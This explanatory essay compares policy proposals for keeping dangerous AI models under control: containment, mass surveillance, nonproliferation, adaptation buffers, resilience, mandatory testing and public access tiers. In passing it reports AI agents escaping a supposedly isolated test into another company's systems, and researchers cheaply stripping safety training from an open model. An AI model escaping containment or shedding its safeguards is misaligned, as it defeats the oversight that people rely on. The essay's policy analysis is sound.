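Suleyman's best argument for such a broad programme is that both extremes are dangerous. In *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, a 2023 interview with the career advice group 80,000 Hours, he said that publishing every new generation of models would give small groups powers like those of a state. He thought centralised power was equally bad because it can lead to authoritarianism. He accepted someone else's comparison of limiting open-source AI to stopping the rain by catching it in your hands, but thought the attempt was necessary anyway.

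Mitcham and Fuchs (2024), in *AI's Wave*, a review for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, call many of Suleyman's proposals naive. They contrast AI safety with the moon landing, which was hard but had a clear engineering goal, and compare it to ending poverty, where people disagree about what the problem is and each attempted solution changes it. They also ask who the "we" in his proposals is, and whether any country or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development around the world.

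Suleyman partly anticipated the complaint about "we". He admits that no such group exists and proposes building one as step 9. Some of the steps don't need it, since the UK AI Security Institute already tests models and the United States already restricts chip exports. The criticism is much stronger against step 7, a treaty on dangerous models, because the countries that make them would have to agree and somebody would have to check that they comply.

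More recently, in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) asks how people could contain a superintelligence designed to keep getting smarter than they are, "let alone align" it, meaning give it good enough aims that it does not harm them. He has since said that containment must come first, because nobody can steer a system they cannot control. This makes sense as a precaution, since barriers do not depend on the system having good aims. But a system has to act in the world to be useful, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly isolated test and into Hugging Face's computers. If barriers fail against current models, the aims of a much more capable one matter a great deal. Suleyman proposes building systems for particular fields such as medicine, with less autonomy, which he expects to be easier both to contain and to align. He concedes that developers of less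 safe systems may be able to move faster.

### Watching people instead of software

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also considers a technology with no bottleneck, but he proposes a much more drastic remedy. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would make the same discovery, and no government could get rid of all the glass and metal. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that real bombs need materials that are hard to make.

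Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone wants to prevent, no institution can reliably solve the gravest problems between states, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

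Bostrom finds that none of the usual controls works in general. Secrecy lasts only until somebody rediscovers the secret. Restricting materials fails if they are already widely available, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Risk assessment helps only if it leads to some other measure. This leaves surveillance that can interrupt an attack during its preparation, and a global authority that can make every state carry out that surveillance.

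In Bostrom's example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software flags suspicious activity to an officer, who can send the police. Bostrom calculates that if the tags cost $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world economic output. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction and could not be deterred. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people, so a system that stopped 99.9 percent of them would still miss at least eight.

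Applied to dangerous software, this programme has an advantage over every control on copies, because police who can see what people type do not need to know where a model came from or whether its safeguards still work. But such a system would take years to build, and a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. Bostrom therefore suggests that a state could build it in advance and leave most of it unused. He admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", and proposes requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates. He does not conclude that building it would be right on balance, because his paper leaves out most of the arguments against it.

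The astronomer Milan Ćirković replies in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to stop. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who turns against humanity after the Cultural Revolution destroys her family. The effect is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence of how large it is. Doubling the number of would-be destroyers would raise the number who get past Bostrom's police from 8 to 16, still far below 8,000. Ćirković's argument is more convincing against surveillance that is oppressive and works badly, which is probably the more likely kind.

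Ćirković would rather map future technologies so that governments can avoid the dangerous ones. This would be difficult for AI models, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making mass destruction easier for small groups and warns against relying too much on governance.

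Bostrom also suggests much milder measures. One is a biological form of hosted access, in which a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order so that people no longer buy their own synthesis machines.

### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose controlling models more than people. They argue that states can deter each other by threatening to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. Terrorists are less predictable, so they want to limit what terrorists can do, as nuclear nonproliferation does by guarding fissile material.

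Their nonproliferation programme has three parts. Compute security makes sure AI chips go to legitimate users, and governments would decide who counts as one. Information security protects model weights and important research. AI security covers safeguards that keep models controllable and reliable. The strongest reason for the programme is that it requires little trust between states, since none of them wants terrorists to have such weapons. It is less certain whether the United States and China could work together on this. Members of a dialogue between them explored the question in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*.

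Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, accepts the danger but thinks the programme has the wrong target. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) distinguishes the best models at any given time from models that can do one particular thing. The best models keep getting more expensive to train. But once one model can help a novice make a known virus, it quickly becomes cheaper to build another that can do the same. To stop terrorists, a government has to restrict that same ability forever, however cheap it becomes.

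Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few large plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. If computing needs keep halving every eight months, a job that takes 10,000 chips today will take two or three in eight years. The programme would become both more intrusive and less effective.

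The argument does not apply to every control on chips. Toner thinks export controls cannot stop somebody from running eight processors in a basement, but could realistically limit how many organisations can train the most advanced models. She also suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, perhaps because they expect AI to advance too fast for any policy to last much longer. She has little objection to such a delay, but she reads Hendrycks and his co-authors as proposing to restrict access indefinitely.

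### Preparing for the copy that gets out

Toner calls the period between the first model with a dangerous ability and the point when that ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". If dangerous models will spread anyway, this period is valuable mainly for preparation. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which systems people develop and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls also block beneficial uses.

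During this period, Toner proposes that governments help power and water companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these as examples and says that experts in each field should choose the actual measures. Governments could lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a model for a limited time, or by forecasting its abilities earlier. Forecasting may be especially useful when defenses take longer to build than the buffer lasts. If a power company needs two years to rebuild its security and an open-weight model follows the first closed one after seven months, the company has to start work 17 months before the closed model comes out.

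Toner admits that her approach may fail if AI advances very quickly or several dangers arrive together. She also does not expect it to work against AI systems that try to take control, because society has no experience of adapting to that.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, put even less trust in restriction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that society should treat AI like earlier general-purpose technologies and invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), they add that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint. One discovery that makes training much cheaper could cause nonproliferation to fail, and the damage would be worse in a society that had relied on it.

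Kapoor and Narayanan also expect such a programme to keep growing. For it to work, governments would need to restrict open-weight models and perhaps hosted ones too, then license new releases and possibly limit where researchers can travel. Each new kind of software might call for another set of restrictions, whereas the nuclear regime did not have to start again every few years. They do not reject every control. They consider export limits on chips a modest step and think testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

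Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. For years anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws much faster than a person can. Defenders adopted these programs, often with better access than attackers to the systems being tested, and software became safer. The comparison is weaker for current models because they can also write the exploit, whereas many of the older tools only find where a program crashes, and an expert must work out how to exploit it. Defences can also fail to reach those who need them, as when WannaCry hit hospitals two months after a patch was released. They accept that earlier transitions were painful, and recall teenagers who brought down major websites.

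The journalist Derek Thompson thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because even its developers do not know what dangers a model will bring. He thinks this may justify stopping companies from selling a product that is too dangerous. His point is a problem for the optimism of the opponents who replied to him. It is also a problem for resilience, since it is hard to prepare for an attack that nobody has foreseen, though general measures such as disease monitoring and good backups would still help.

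Kapoor and Narayanan themselves raise the most awkward objection to resilience. It needs money from legislatures, cooperation between agencies and work by thousands of hospitals, schools and companies. They say the US government has done badly at this kind of policy, which makes a quick order to a few AI companies look attractive. Their programme may be better in principle but still lose months that a restriction would have gained.

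### Testing models before release

Amodei, whose company sells hosted models, defends restriction in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) by arguing that the motive and the ability to cause mass death rarely occur in the same person. He observes that the people able to release a plague have mostly been highly trained, with good careers and a lot to lose, while those who want to kill at random usually lack the skill and patience. In his view, a model that guides an ordinary person through every step would remove this protection, and only one person among millions would have to succeed.

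By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might double or triple a person's chance of success in some relevant areas. The danger depends on how likely success was to begin with. If one attempt in 100,000 would otherwise succeed, tripling the rate gives three in 100,000, which matters only if very many people try. Amodei thinks the best objection is that few people may try, because the work takes months and could infect the attacker, but he considers this protection too weak to rely on.

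Amodei's first proposal is guardrails. Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons account for nearly 5 percent of the cost of running some models. A competitor could save money by leaving them out, so Amodei wants legal rules that apply to everyone. In January he recommended starting with transparency rules and adding stricter ones as evidence accumulated. A few months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had provided that evidence, and proposed regulating advanced models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

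Amodei proposes that outside testers, either a government agency or approved private bodies, examine every model above a threshold of computing power. They would check for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. Developers would have to protect their weights and report serious incidents. Democracies would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. Amodei opposes banning open-weight models as a category, but the tests would apply to them too.

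The falling costs Toner points to are a problem for a fixed computing threshold. The threshold covers the largest models of the day, but a few years later a model with the same dangerous ability may fall below it. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and so test more and more models, or find another way to choose which models to test.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes the most serious objection, that limited releases, export controls and heavy guardrails could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies while drawing money and attention away from the weak systems that make cyberattacks so damaging. Amodei takes the concentration of power seriously. He lists AI companies among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power, and writes that neither companies nor governments can be completely trusted with it. He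 suggests rules against political favouritism in blocking models, limits on domestic surveillance and more outside oversight of companies. These measures would restrain the people in control without increasing their number.

The Washington Examiner's *The real AI doomsday scenario* objects that Amodei's approach would send open-source models to "software jail". This misdescribes his stated position but points to a likely effect. A tester who considers that users can remove safeguards from open-weight models would fail some that would pass as hosted services. Whether that is a fault depends on how dangerous those models are.

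### Access tiers run by public bodies

Amodei's testers would decide whether a developer may release a model. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a proposal from autumn 2026, Toh and Jain would also have public bodies decide who may use it. They point out that Shevlane's structured access and Solaiman's levels of release both leave that choice to the developer. They want national AI safety institutes to run the tiers within each country, and an international standards body to publish common criteria.

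The first tier, for learning, has deliberately limited models that anyone could download anonymously. The second is for research and business, with registration and monitoring that get stricter as models become more capable. The third contains the most advanced models. Only approved organisations could use these, for approved purposes, and nobody could download the weights.

Each model gets a score from 1 to 3 for its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its intended use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest score determines the tier:

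T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S).

A single score of 3 is enough to put a program in the third tier. For example, a moderately capable program that scores 2 on the other three measures goes there if it scores 3 on autonomy because it can run for days and spend money without asking. Calling a product educational cannot lower its tier. The rule is cautious, but its weakness is that one doubtful score is enough to restrict a harmless product.

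Toh and Jain also write the permitted breadth of access, X, as a number from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download the model anonymously), with a ceiling B that depends on the same four factors:

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S).

The ceiling falls as capability, autonomy or possible consequences increase, and rises with demonstrated safety. The formula comes without values for B, so it states a principle, but an official could not use it to decide what to do with a particular model.

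Some writers want a public body, rather than developers, to decide whether a model's weights are published. Their strongest reason is that a test of published weights is a poor guide to what people will make from them. Researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with less than $200 of computing. A public body could take this into account even when a developer wanted to publish. It could also reduce the conflict of interest in letting a company choose its own customers, though officials may also favour some customers over others.

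Toh and Jain themselves raise the main objections to their proposal, which are that weights leak, some developers will publish regardless of the rules, and restricting the best models concentrates power. They claim only that it would make the spread of advanced models rarer and more expensive. The proposal also depends heavily on cooperation between countries. Kimi K3, for example, would probably belong in the third tier, but its weights are already public, and an American or British institute has no authority over its developer, Moonshot.

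*Beyond the Binary*, the 2025 proposal for tiered release, falls between this and the present system. It assigns separate tasks to developers and their funders, independent evaluators, and governments, and it pairs each wider release with investment in public preparedness. It regulates which weights developers publish more than who may use them, so it needs fewer identity checks.

### The four answers compared

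| Programme | What it controls | Who decides | What must be true | When a copy escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps | Chips, dangerous abilities, company conduct | Governments, companies and the public | Many separate groups cooperate | No specific remedy |
| Policing and global governance | What people do | States under a global authority | Surveillance is almost perfect and its operators are trustworthy | Police watch whoever uses it |
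| Nonproliferation | Chips, weights, safeguards | Governments | Dangerous abilities stay expensive | Chip controls limit who can run it |
| Adaptation buffers | Spread, for a limited time | Governments, companies and local bodies | Defences are ready before the model spreads | Planned for from the start |
| Resilience | Weak points in society | Many public and private bodies | Defence can keep up, and governments can organise it | The same defences apply |
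| Mandatory testing | Releases, weights, chips | Government, on outside testers' advice | Tests find the danger in time | Biological and cyber defences, which may be too weak |
| Public access tiers | Who may use each model | AI safety institutes and a standards body | Countries coordinate, and leaks are rare | Control over that copy is lost |

### Disagreements about facts

Writers give different figures for how fast dangerous abilities spread, partly because they measure different things. Toner wrote in 2025 that a job that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop only a couple of years later. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. These claims can both be right. Kimi K3, for example, was publicly available within months of comparable closed models but still needed 64 accelerators.

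AISI's estimate of four to seven months for hacking supports those who want to prepare. Restricting a model for that long may be worthwhile, but nonproliferation requires indefinite control. The record is less informative about abilities that no published model has yet. A developer who discovered such an ability could still withhold it, and the result would depend on how soon someone else discovered it.

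Writers also disagree about how well society can defend itself, especially in biology. Amodei is fairly hopeful about cyber defence, where investment might let defenders keep up, but expects defences against a virus to come too late to prevent much of the damage. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker must first obtain materials, use specialised equipment and master skills that are hard to learn from text, and that society can guard those steps without controlling AI.

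Both sides want companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. In a study Amodei cites, 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Amodei considers screening an addition to guardrails, while Kapoor and Narayanan would rely on it more heavily. Experiments could narrow this disagreement by testing whether novices with an unrestricted model can complete harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. The practical obstacles would look stronger if the novices repeatedly failed, but if they usually succeeded, it would be much harder to justify publishing such a model before the screening worked.

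### Disagreements about values

Better measurements would not settle how much surveillance people should accept. Bostrom thinks even people very suspicious of surveillance would want much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the destruction of whole regions. Amodei worries about the same kind of attack but calls domestic mass surveillance with AI entirely illegitimate. Toner rejects long-term nonproliferation partly because enforcing it would damage freedom. Kapoor and Narayanan think a restriction needs a stronger justification if it comes before any harm has occurred, falls on people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses ordinary democratic procedures.

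The writers split along different lines over concentrated power. Suleyman, Amodei, and Toh and Jain accept some concentration to keep powerful tools away from people who would misuse them, and look for ways to supervise whoever holds the tools. The Stimson Center, in its objection, gives more weight to the danger from the holders. A person's view probably depends on which institutions they trust. Someone who trusts their government may welcome a public body that assigns access, while a dissident may prefer a model that no official can switch off.

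The writers also tolerate different kinds of risk. Suppose everyone agreed that publishing a model would raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, which is an average of 2,000 more deaths a year. One person might publish the model anyway if it would save more lives than that through better medicine and security. Another might refuse because the deaths would be irreversible, while refusing would only delay medical progress by a few years.
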